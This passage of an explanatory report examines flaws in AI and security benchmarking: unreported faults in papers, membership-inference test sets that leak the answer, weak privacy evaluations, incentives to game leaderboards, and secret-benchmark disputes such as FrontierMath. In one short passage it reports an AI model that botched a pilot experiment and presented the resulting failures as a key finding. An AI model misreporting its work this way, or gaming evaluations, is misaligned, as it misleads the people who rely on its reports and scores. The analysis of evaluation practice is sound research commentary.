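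Others adopted the term "benchmarking crimes". A TU Delft course reading titled *Benchmarking Crimes* extends Heiser's list to any use of benchmarks. A 2018 preprint about security research, also titled *Benchmarking Crimes*, kept the word "crimes" but explained that it was hyperbole. In the 2019 version, the researchers wrote "benchmarking flaws" instead because they were not alleging intent.

### Two benchmarking crimes in numbers

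Benchmarks in this tradition are mostly programs to run rather than questions to answer. A typical security paper proposes a defence that makes software harder to attack but also slower, and the benchmark measures the slowdown, called overhead. Authors want low overhead, and some treat 5% as the acceptable limit.

In *SoK: Benchmarking Flaws in Systems Security*, van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues checked 50 systems security papers from four leading security conferences for 22 benchmarking faults. Sixteen of the papers were from 2010 and 34 from 2015. Two people judged each paper independently, then discussed the eight on which they disagreed. The average paper had five faults, counting cases where the paper described its method too vaguely to judge, and only one paper had none.

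The most common fault, found in 80% of the papers, was not indicating whether a result could be due to random variation. Bean and colleagues found the same omission in most papers that introduce language model benchmarks. The next most common fault, found in 69% of the papers where it could apply, was running only part of a test suite without proper justification.

Suppose a suite has 12 programs, and a defence slows 11 of them by 3% and the twelfth, which uses memory heavily, by 60%. The right average for ratios is the geometric mean, so the overall overhead is (1.03¹¹ × 1.60)^(1/12) − 1, or about 6.9%. If the authors leave out the twelfth program, the overhead is 3%, which falls below the 5% mark. They may have a good reason, such as a prototype that can't run that program. But readers who don't know about the omission will compare the 3% with a rival's result on all 12. Four papers in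 the sample dropped programs from SPEC CPU, a standard suite, without saying so.

Researchers can also miss a defence's overhead by testing it on a server that is mostly idle. Suppose a server uses 10% of its processor's capacity to answer 1,000 requests a second, and a defence doubles the work for each request. The server still answers 1,000 requests a second, now with 20% of its capacity, so researchers who measure only the number of requests will report no overhead. At full load, the defence would cut the server's output from 10,000 requests a second to 5,000. Researchers took no precaution against this in fifteen papers.

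Both faults make the authors' work look better, but van der Kouwe and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate cheating. They did not contact any authors, and cheating would rarely be visible in a paper. One of their checks suggests carelessness instead, because the errors it found made the authors' results look worse. Several papers averaged overheads with the ordinary mean, which is never lower than the geometric mean. When van der Kouwe and colleagues recalculated eight of these averages, four hardly changed, but the other four had overstated the authors' own overhead, in one case by more than double.

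Other mistakes favored the authors' own system, as in all four papers that treated competing systems unfairly. This could happen without bad intent, because authors have more reason to look for a mistake when a result is disappointing than when it is pleasing. Van der Kouwe and colleagues also can't rule out that reviewers are more likely to accept a paper if an inconspicuous fault improves its results.

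Heiser's list seems to have had little effect on security papers in its first five years. In both 2010 and 2015, about 30% of the applicable checks found a fault or a description too vague to judge. The comparison is rough because the 2010 sample is small and popular topics had changed. Failure to test every claimed contribution did become rarer, falling from six of the 16 papers from 2010 to none of the 34 from 2015.

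### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) did a similar check of 72 papers that use language models, published in 2023 and 2024 at four leading security and four leading software engineering conferences. Some papers used a model for security work, such as finding vulnerable code, and others tested the security or safety of the models themselves. Two reviewers from a team of 15 independently assessed each paper for nine pitfalls, then compared their ratings.

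The table counts a paper as affected if the reviewers rated a pitfall as present, partly present or likely present.

| Pitfall | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little detail to identify the exact model | at least 62 | 0 |
| Test data in the training data, or other leakage | 47 | 10 |
| Conclusions about models the authors did not test | 34 | 5 |
| Inputs too long for the model, so that part is cut off | 24 | 10 |
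| The same prompt for every model, or a poor prompt | 23 | 5 |
| A model that may rely on irrelevant clues | 22 | 2 |
| Web data used without checks for malicious content | at least 20 | 0 |
| Unchecked labels written by a language model | 15 | 9 |
| Training on text that other models wrote | at least 10 | 0 |

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall fully or partly present, though 62 would qualify just for failing to identify the model precisely. Authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls in their papers (the individual counts imply 41 out of 261), and they never discussed three of the kinds.

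A missing version number can matter a great deal. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published hate speech detector and ran it with different versions of GPT-4. One way to compare the versions is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

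F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, and it is low if either one is low. One GPT-4 version had a precision of 87.1% and a recall of 82.1%, which gives an F1 of 0.84. A later version had a higher precision of 95.5% but a recall of only 41.0%, so its F1 was 0.57. A reader who knows only that a paper used "GPT-4" can't tell which result to expect.

Evertz and colleagues also measured how much leaked test data raises scores. They took three public datasets of program code and set aside a fifth of each for testing. They trained CodeT5+, a small model for code, on the rest of each dataset to recognise vulnerable functions. Then they trained five more copies for each dataset, adding between 20% and 100% of the test examples to the training data. Leaking 20% of the test examples raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and larger leaks raised it almost in proportion, roughly as the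 formula given earlier for leaked questions would predict.

These copies were trained on the leaked examples ten times during short, specialised training. A test example that appears once in a huge collection of web text would probably have a weaker effect, so the figures should not be used to correct the scores in the 47 affected papers.

It is also uncertain how many of those papers had a leak. For 27 of them, the reviewers rated leakage only as likely, for example because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. Evertz and colleagues looked for signs of a real leak in PrimeVul, one of the three datasets. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 programmers' notes on code changes, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of the missing halves, even approximately. Some of the 27 may therefore be false alarms, although a model can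 learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

Some of the pitfalls would tend to lower a score. For example, a model is unlikely to find a bug in code it never receives. Eight of the 15 papers on finding vulnerabilities used at least one model that could take in no more than 512 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and about half of the vulnerable functions in the three datasets are longer than that.

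The reviewers' agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.55. The study had no comparison group from NLP or HCI, so it can't show that security researchers are more careless than other researchers.

### Tests that gave away the answer

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The text might be a private letter, a copyrighted book or a benchmark question. A simple method measures how well the model predicts each word, since models tend to predict text they were trained on better than new text. Security researchers call these methods attacks, because a successful one would reveal something about private data.

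To test a membership inference attack, researchers need texts that were in a model's training data (members) and comparable texts that were not (non-members). Developers of leading models seldom publish their training data, so researchers have had to guess which texts are which. In WikiMIA, a popular test set, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. Only the older pages could have been in the training data of a model trained between those dates.

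Researchers usually measure an attack's success by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The attack introduced with WikiMIA reached 0.74 against Meta's LLaMA-30B.

However, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, with no access to a language model. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA. The most useful words were mostly years, since a text that mentions 2023 can't have been written in 2016.

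Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found the same weakness in eight test sets. On all eight, a method that ignored the model beat the best reported attack, though on some by less than a percentage point. On WikiMIA, the best published attack identified 43.2% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. At the same error rate, checking whether the latest date in a text fell before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a word-count classifier identified 94.7%.

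These comparisons show that the tests could not distinguish an attack that detects training data from one that detects old writing, but they do not prove that the attacks relied only on a text's age. Telling the two kinds of attack apart requires members and non-members drawn at random from the same collection. On a test set close to this ideal, Meeus and colleagues found that neither the original attacks nor five newer ones did significantly better than guessing.

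Removing the differences afterwards is hard, as Meeus and colleagues knew from an earlier test set that some of them had built with books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They had matched the books' publication years to avoid the problem with dates, but a word-count classifier still separated members from non-members almost perfectly, because the library had changed the standard text it adds to each book. Das and colleagues noticed that even a switch in web links from ".htm" to ".html" distinguished the two groups. Meeus and colleagues then removed the first and last tenth of every book, and the classifier still reached 0.89, partly because the newer files contained fewer offensive words.

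By late 2024, researchers had used data with this kind of flaw to evaluate at least ten new attacks. The mistake also affected work that relied on these attacks, such as studies of whether a model had "unlearned" a text. An attack that doesn't work will fail to detect the text even if the model hasn't unlearned it.

Recent test sets are built more carefully. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses models whose developers published the shuffled order of the training data. It takes a model partway through training and compares texts the model has already been trained on with texts that come later in the order. Classifiers without access to the model did no better than chance, as they should on a fair test. None of the six attacks tried on the Pythia family of models had an AUC significantly above 0.5 either. Wang and colleagues note that a kind of attack that involves training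 many comparison models, and so needs far more compute, can succeed.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results from 18 attacks on carefully matched texts, but the best still averaged only 0.68. An attack with that score ranks a text outside the training data above one inside it about one time in three, which is too unreliable to accuse a developer of training on a particular question. Curated maths problems, including those from GSM8K, were much easier to detect than other kinds of text.

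### Privacy for the average record

Researchers also use membership inference to test privacy defences, which are training methods meant to stop a model from revealing whose data it learned from. A weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, describe three common errors: averaging the leakage over all records, using an attack that is weak or unsuited to the defence, and comparing the defence with a poor version of an established method.

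A deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame" illustrates the problem with averaging privacy across records. It announces whether one person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 records, an attacker's rate of correct identifications could exceed the rate of false alarms by at most 1 in 50,000. By that measure, the defence looks almost perfectly private, and would look even better with more records, although the person it names has no privacy.

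Real models also expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They set the attack to wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-members. Averaged over all photographs, it identified about 4% of members, but for the most vulnerable photograph it succeeded 99.9% of the time. The most exposed photographs tended to be mislabelled or odd, such as a boat on land.

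Aerni and colleagues then retested five defences with attacks adapted to each one, using records chosen to resemble the most vulnerable ones. Measured leakage rose by a factor of two to more than 50, and the defence that had looked most private on average ranked second-worst.

Aerni and colleagues also compared the defences with DP-SGD, an established training method that limits each record's influence and adds random noise. With enough noise, it mathematically guarantees privacy but makes the model less accurate. None of the five original evaluations compared its defence with a version of DP-SGD that exceeded 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The team tuned a version to 91%, and the other defences with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as it did.

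At that setting the mathematical guarantee is meaningless, so DP-SGD did best only as a practical defence. Two of the other defences were slightly more accurate, at about 92–93%. The experiments used one set of photographs and no language models, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The objection to averaging applies to any data, though, because an average can be low even when one person is badly exposed.

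Comparing a new method with a poorly tuned baseline is an old way to make the method look good, and authors obviously benefit from doing so. But they may also have copied the comparison from earlier papers, and Aerni and colleagues do not accuse anyone of choosing a weak baseline on purpose.

### Does silence mean that authors did not know?

Security researchers rarely discuss how their own tests could fail, which seems odd given their training. One explanation is that the attacker in a security paper usually targets the software rather than the experiment. The two systems/privacy researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed did worry about contaminated data and deliberate attacks, but they were judging other people's scores.

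Evertz and colleagues suggest that most of the undiscussed pitfalls went unrecognised, but their counts don't establish this, because researchers who notice a problem can often fix it, leaving no pitfall to record. This matters most for missing model details, since someone who realises that the exact version is important will normally state it. A paper that discussed the omission and still left the version out would be strange. Without the three kinds of pitfall that nobody discussed, the share discussed rises from 15.7% to about 25%.

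Authors were also much more likely to discuss a clear problem than a possible one. Seven of the 15 papers where leakage was clearly present discussed it, compared with one of the 27 where it was only likely. The counts for all the pitfalls include 74 ratings of "likely present", and authors discussed only one of those cases. Some of these authors may have considered the risk and decided it was too small to mention.

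Others may have known about a problem and kept quiet. A reviewer who shares Heiser's attitude might reject a paper for a fault that its authors admit, but miss the same fault if they don't mention it. Calling faults crimes may encourage researchers to avoid them, but it also gives researchers a reason not to disclose them.

Authors who leave out a model's version are most likely being inattentive, since stating it takes a few words and hiding it seldom makes a result look better. It is harder to tell why a paper doesn't mention a possible leak, because an author who suspects one could lose a good score by disclosing it. Neither Evertz and colleagues nor van der Kouwe and colleagues asked authors what they had known, so their figures measure how common the faults are, not how many researchers are aware of them.

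The same gap makes it hard to tell careless evaluation from gaming, because a leak the authors missed can look identical in print to one they concealed. None of these studies identifies a proven case of gaming, and some of the faults they count make a paper's own results look worse.

Some researchers in these fields know about the faults, since they wrote the criticism. Van der Kouwe and colleagues admit that their own earlier papers had flaws, and Meeus and colleagues exposed flaws in a test set that some of them had built. But public criticism does not reach or persuade everyone. Shi and colleagues list a 2025 successor to WikiMIA that again takes its members from before 2017 and its non-members from years later. Its makers may have missed the criticism or thought the design good enough, and we cannot tell which from the test set alone.

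## Why do researchers keep using scores they distrust?

Researchers who distrust a leaderboard still have to pick a model from hundreds, compare their results with other people's, and win over reviewers or customers. A rough score may be good enough for picking a model. A flawed but common measure may be more practical for comparing results than a better one that nobody else uses. Researchers who stop competing on scores while their rivals continue may lose papers, customers or funding to them.

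These explanations predict different behaviour. Someone who uses scores only to make a shortlist should ignore a one-point lead, but someone competing for a customer may be unable to ignore it.

### A rough score can narrow a search

Using benchmark scores while distrusting them can be sensible, because even a poor measure can help a user choose a model. Suppose a user has ten models to choose from, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how useful they are for the user's own work. The scores then account for only a quarter of the variation in usefulness. If scores and usefulness are jointly normal, the top scorer will on average be 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 standard deviations more useful than a model picked at random. A perfect test would gain 1.54 standard deviations on average, so the poor scores give half the possible benefit for a minute's reading.

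Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, describes a similar use in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. For years, researchers tested image recognition designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, then scaled up the promising ones to ImageNet, a much larger benchmark. According to folklore, some of the best ImageNet designs began this way. Researchers later found that the two benchmarks rank popular models in largely the same order.

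This explains why an engineer might glance at a leaderboard before running tests, but not why a company advertises a lead of one point. It may not describe most researchers either, since few of the people Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed used leaderboards this way.

### A shared test saves everyone work

If ten teams each test a new method on their own private data, a full comparison requires every team to run the other nine methods. That makes 90 extra runs, all done by people who didn't build the method and might set it up badly. A shared test requires only ten runs, one per method, even if some of its questions are bad.

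In *The emerging science of benchmarks*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, Hardt (2024) called benchmarks the keystone that holds the field together. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how benchmarks grew from a tool for funding decisions into the main way of coordinating research around shared problems. It also cites Hardt's "iron rule" of machine learning, that a new method largely has to beat the state of the art to be justified.

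Shared benchmarks can also change what funders support. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, recounts that a 1987 speech benchmark showed the best AI methods failing to beat simple statistical ones, which helped bring on a long funding drought. In 2012 a neural network's win on ImageNet revived interest. Church and Kordoni remember the 1980s differently, crediting evaluation with bringing money back to speech and language research.

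People who value a test because others use it are likely to be slow to abandon it, even when they know it is faulty. SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern, since Meta kept reporting scores on it after OpenAI dropped it. Finding a better replacement is also hard. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

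Coordination can't be the only reason researchers keep using scores they distrust. People who only wanted comparable results would insist on the same harness for every model, but the companies that reported DeepSWE scores in September 2026 did not.

### What it costs to stop alone

Two developers with equally good models share a hypothetical $100 million market. Each can spend $10 million to raise its benchmark score without improving its model. If only one does, it wins $20 million of business from the other because of its higher score. The table shows what each developer keeps, in millions of dollars.

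| | B does not spend | B spends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A does not spend** | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 60 |
| **A spends** | A 60, B 30 | A 40, B 40 |

Whatever B does, A is $10 million better off spending, and the same is true for B. Both therefore spend and end up with $40 million each, when they would have had $50 million each if neither had spent. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither developer trusts the score, as long as some customers do.

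Several changes would alter the outcome:

- If customers ran their own tests and a higher score won only $5 million of business, spending would cost more than it brought in, and both developers would stop.
- A penalty works if its expected cost exceeds $10 million. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, the loss would have to be more than $40 million.
- An agreement to stop could hold over many launches. A developer that broke it would gain $10 million once, then lose $10 million at every later launch if its rival also went back to spending. But this works only if each can see what the other is doing, and selective disclosure is hard to see from outside.
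- If the money also made the models better, customers would get something for it, and the competition would be at least partly useful.

A promise to behave well changes nothing by itself, because each developer would still gain by breaking it.

The numbers are invented, but developers clearly think scores help sell models. Hardt notes that technology executives recite MMLU results to shareholders. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra advertises 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench. Academics face a similar problem if reviewers favour papers with record scores.

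The incentive explanation also predicts that people who gain nothing from a high rank will care less about it. The contrast between NLP and the other subfields in the interviews by Sadeghi and colleagues fits this prediction, though eight people are too few to confirm it. No one knows how much a developer would lose by no longer competing for rank. The loss may be smaller than companies fear if many customers rely on their own tests.

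Of the three explanations, incentives best account for fights over first place. They do little to explain why people with nothing to sell look at leaderboards. For them, having a rough guide is reason enough.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Benchmark scores are useful as a rough guide only if they rank models in a meaningful order. Hardt argues that they often do, even when the scores are wrong.

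Hardt's 2025 book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* lists the usual complaints about benchmarks, including gaming, Goodhart's law and models that exploit quirks in the data. In his essay of the same title, Hardt accepts them all. According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked test sets away, but they put them on the internet and competed on them for years. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked even though they shouldn't have.

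The best evidence comes from researchers who rebuilt old tests. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new pictures, following the original method as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, even though there had been more time to tune them to the original test, which suggests that such tuning did not cause the drop.

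*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the experiment to ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% there, and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking stayed almost exactly the same. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. For example, a model that beat another by 80% to 70% on the old pictures might beat it by 69% to 57% on the new ones. If repeated use of the test had caused the drop, gains should have shrunk on the new test, and the newest models should have lost the most. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures.

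Hardt cites an even tougher check that used ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. Researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. He concludes that science can rely on benchmarks for rankings but not for scores.

*Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* is less optimistic and argues that new methods often fail to perform as expected on data similar to the benchmark. The two views are compatible if "as expected" refers to the score, since every model can fall short of its published accuracy without the ranking changing. But a reliable ranking won't help someone who needs the score to decide whether a model is accurate enough to use.

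The replications also tested only whether scores held up after researchers had reused a public test for years, mostly in good faith, while training on a separate set of pictures. They provide little evidence about what happens if some developers train on the test and others don't.

### When the order breaks down

Simple arithmetic shows both why rankings can survive inflated scores and when they can't. Let a be a model's score without gaming, b the points that gaming adds, and e the error due to chance. The gap between models A and B is then:

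score_A − score_B = (a_A − a_B) + (b_A − b_B) + (e_A − e_B)

If gaming adds the same number of points to two models' scores, the gap between them doesn't change. If the same share of test questions leaks to both, the gap narrows but the better model stays ahead. The leak that raised a model from 60% to 67% in the earlier example would raise a 65% model to 71%.

A weaker model can outrank a stronger one when the difference in their score inflation, together with chance, is larger than the stronger model's true lead. This can happen because developers game the benchmark to different degrees or because the models are nearly equal.

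Differences in preparation can change scores a lot. The 99.9% that OpenAI advertised on ARC-AGI-3 came from its own harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests. Willison points out that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default harness and cost more to run ($26,000 rather than $19,000). A rival with equal ability could score 37 points lower just by using the default. Hardt also worries about unequal training on the test task, and recommends giving every model the same extra training, a remedy he tested with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner.

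Frontier models often score too close together to rank reliably. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7 (90% confidence interval 140.9 to 143.7), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March 2025 a score of 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3) and OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). Gemini's interval overlaps with both of the others, but those of o1 and o3 don't overlap, so researchers can rank o3 above o1 much more confidently than they can place Gemini between them.

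A combined score can also hide differences between domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks alone. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, so Astra's overall lead of two points equals about seven weeks of progress.

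In November 2026, the order of their successors depended on who ranked them. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2 overall but ahead of it on tests of robotics and interactive 3D design. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put Astra first on their own 206 tasks, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. Their tasks cover fields they consider especially valuable for AI, such as chip design and finance. Such rankings can disagree without any gaming, because two models with different strengths can swap places when the weights change.

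Hardt also recognises that adding weak models to a benchmark that combines many tasks can reorder the strong ones. Suppose a ranking gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each task. Model A beats model B on the first two of three tasks and loses on the third, so A leads by two points to one. Two weak models then join the ranking. They lose to both A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. A now has six points and B has seven, although neither has changed. Hardt therefore doesn't claim that the stability of the ImageNet rankings carries over to today's language model benchmarks.

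### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch AI has tested how well its index reflects models' performance on tasks its own staff do. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), people graded six models' results against the standard Epoch expects of employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but on the work tasks Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task.

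A buyer who relied on the index would have seen no reason to prefer Fable for this kind of work. That is a limit of the index, but it doesn't show that OpenAI gamed the benchmarks behind it. Showing that would require new questions of the same kind as the old ones, as in GSM1k. Epoch's work tasks are of a different kind, and a model can do well on the benchmarks without gaming and still be mediocre at the tasks.

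In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons why benchmark scores diverge from performance on real work. Benchmark makers often calibrate tests against earlier AI systems rather than people, and they often choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models to the benchmark, like a school drilling students for the SAT, which is the only one of the three reasons that could involve gaming.

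The mistakes in that round suggest that easily graded tests might miss poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra set the output limit in a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, produced a cluttered chart. A benchmark that checks code or a final number wouldn't necessarily detect either mistake.

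It is less clear why the November gap was so large. The models' different strengths may not explain it, even though a lead in mathematics could offset weaker software engineering on the index but not in Epoch's daily work. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 already differed in this way in October, when both scored 65% on the work tasks. Fable 5.2 may have improved in ways that the index hardly measures. Chance could also have contributed, because the October round had only five categories of task, and one unusual category can greatly change an average of five.

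The finding that no model met the standard also needs careful interpretation. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If evaluators remove tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always make automation look further away than it is. A score of 65% also doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to replacing an employee, since the missing parts may be the hardest.

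### Has progress been an illusion?

Even if developers can inflate every kind of score, the results that AI systems produced on open mathematics problems in 2026 show that the models have made real progress, beyond developers becoming better at tests. Those problems had no known answers that could have leaked.

In November, a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model took three days to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008 (Linford, 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*). An OpenAI system's proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, was confirmed the same month. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that the proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that physicists appointed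 by OpenAI affirmed this version. Earlier in the year, Claude Fable resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed, and OpenAI's Astra solved ten more major open problems.

Most methods that inflate a benchmark score can't produce a false proof. A company that tries a thousand problems and announces only its ten successes is hiding its failure rate, but it still has ten proofs. A better harness may make a proof easier to find without making it less valid. A model might in principle have picked up an unpublished human solution from its training data, but it is implausible that this happened for a whole series of famous problems.

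These proofs show what AI systems can do at their best, often with a lot of computing power, but they are much weaker evidence of how reliable the systems are. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face*, the newsletter post that reports the Jacobian and Astra results, is mainly about a simple question that Fable got wrong and Google's Gemini got right. Proofs also can't be used to work out how much of a particular rise in SWE-bench scores was real.

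The Remote Labor Index gives some evidence of progress outside mathematics. It uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% by July 2026. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. Part of the first rise may come from better software around the models, and developers could practise on similar projects. But a model can't produce an acceptable animation just by recalling a memorised answer, and clients would benefit from the improvement whatever its source.

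Benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed the questions, reference solutions and model answers in six physics benchmarks. When they checked answers that had been marked wrong, they found that most were the result of a bad reference solution, an ambiguous question or a grading error. After they repaired or removed the flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark. The corrected scores cover only the questions kept after the review, so they aren't strictly comparable with the original ones. They may also be somewhat too high if the reviewers looked harder at answers marked wrong than at answers marked right.

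## Which remedies have researchers proposed, and what can each one detect or prevent?

Hiding a test's questions stops developers from training on them, but a developer can still test ten versions of a model and report only the best score. Every remedy researchers have proposed leaves some form of gaming possible, and some remedies create new problems.

### Secret questions

A model can't memorise questions that its developer has never seen, so keeping a benchmark's questions secret protects against both exact copies in the training data and paraphrases that a search of that data would miss. Secrecy may also discourage narrow preparation. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an economic model in which an employer hides how much each measure of performance will count, so the employee has to work on all of them. In that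 model, secrecy can beat the best open scheme if the employee dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about their own strengths. By analogy, developers have less reason to drill a model for one kind of question if they don't know which kinds will count.

Test questions are hard to keep secret from AI developers because anyone testing a commercial model has to send it every question in full, usually to the developer's own servers. The developer could store the questions and train on them later. Scale AI, a company that sells training data, also runs leaderboards called SEAL on secret questions, and it excludes models that may have been given those questions in an earlier test.

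Outsiders can't verify a SEAL result, study which questions a model got wrong or confirm that the model's developer had never seen the questions. They have to trust Scale, which, Bansal and Maini note, named OpenAI and Cohere as customers while also ranking their models. Bansal and Maini warn that an evaluator in that position could choose topics that suit a client, and that small developers might not be able to afford the same advantage. They suggest that evaluators declare their financial interests and keep their rankings separate from their work for clients, as regulators require in finance.

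An evaluation could be biased even if everyone is honest, because the same staff may write a client's training data and judge the test. Bansal and Maini simulated this by using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for the staff of two firms. Each model answered the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two copies' replies to 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, but Claude preferred that copy only 39.1% of the time. On a scale like Arena's, that copy led by 7 points when GPT-4o judged and trailed by 81 when Claude did.

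Language models tend to favour their own writing, so human staff might show less bias. Bansal and Maini also say they don't see the effect in SEAL's actual rankings.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI kept the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark secret from the public, but OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark, could see most of them. In January 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

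Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors about the partnership. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and said Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI had not seen. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, personally believed OpenAI's score but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation.

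OpenAI denied any misuse. Nat McAleese, one of its researchers, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, and had downloaded the problems only long after finalizing the training data.

When Epoch ran its own test of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, compared with the more than 25% that OpenAI had announced the previous December. The lower score is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the released o3 was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested, and Epoch used a different selection of problems and probably less computing power.

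Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise not to train on the test questions. The dispute arose because the public has to trust whoever holds the questions to a secret test, and in this case one of the competitors held them. Disclosing the funding from the start would have taken little effort and let readers decide how much weight to give the score.

### Publishing the design

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise in which a benchmark's makers hide the questions but publish what they intend to measure and their evidence that the test measures it. One of their examples is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

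Publishing a benchmark's design helps more with badly built tests than with gaming. Readers could object that a test of "reasoning" mostly measures recall, but they couldn't check whether a particular model had seen the questions. Publishing the design would not have resolved the FrontierMath dispute, which was about access to the problems.

Truong and colleagues are also inconsistent about scoring. They say to hide the rule for combining results, but later list scoring criteria among the things to publish. Hiding the rule would make it harder to exploit in the way that Fleisig and colleagues exploited Arena's, but would also prevent outsiders from recomputing the ranking.

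### Replacing the questions

A secret question is much less useful once it leaks, so some benchmarks keep replacing their questions. LiveBench updates its questions monthly and publishes them after use. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, records when each problem appeared so that testers can choose problems newer than a model's training data.

Someone has to keep writing good questions, and Wohnig and colleagues point out that LiveBench relies on one team. It takes less work to generate questions from a template, such as the earlier baker problem with different numbers of trays and rolls, but a model can learn the template.

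Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare. If a model scores 70% in March and its successor scores 74% in June, the June questions may have been easier. Wohnig and colleagues think the fairest method is to write the questions before any of the models is released, test every model at the same time and never reuse the questions. But developers would have to wait for the next round, and models from different rounds would still have taken different tests. Testing each model as soon as it arrives avoids the wait, but testing a company's first model may expose the questions to its second.

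### Auditing an old score with new questions

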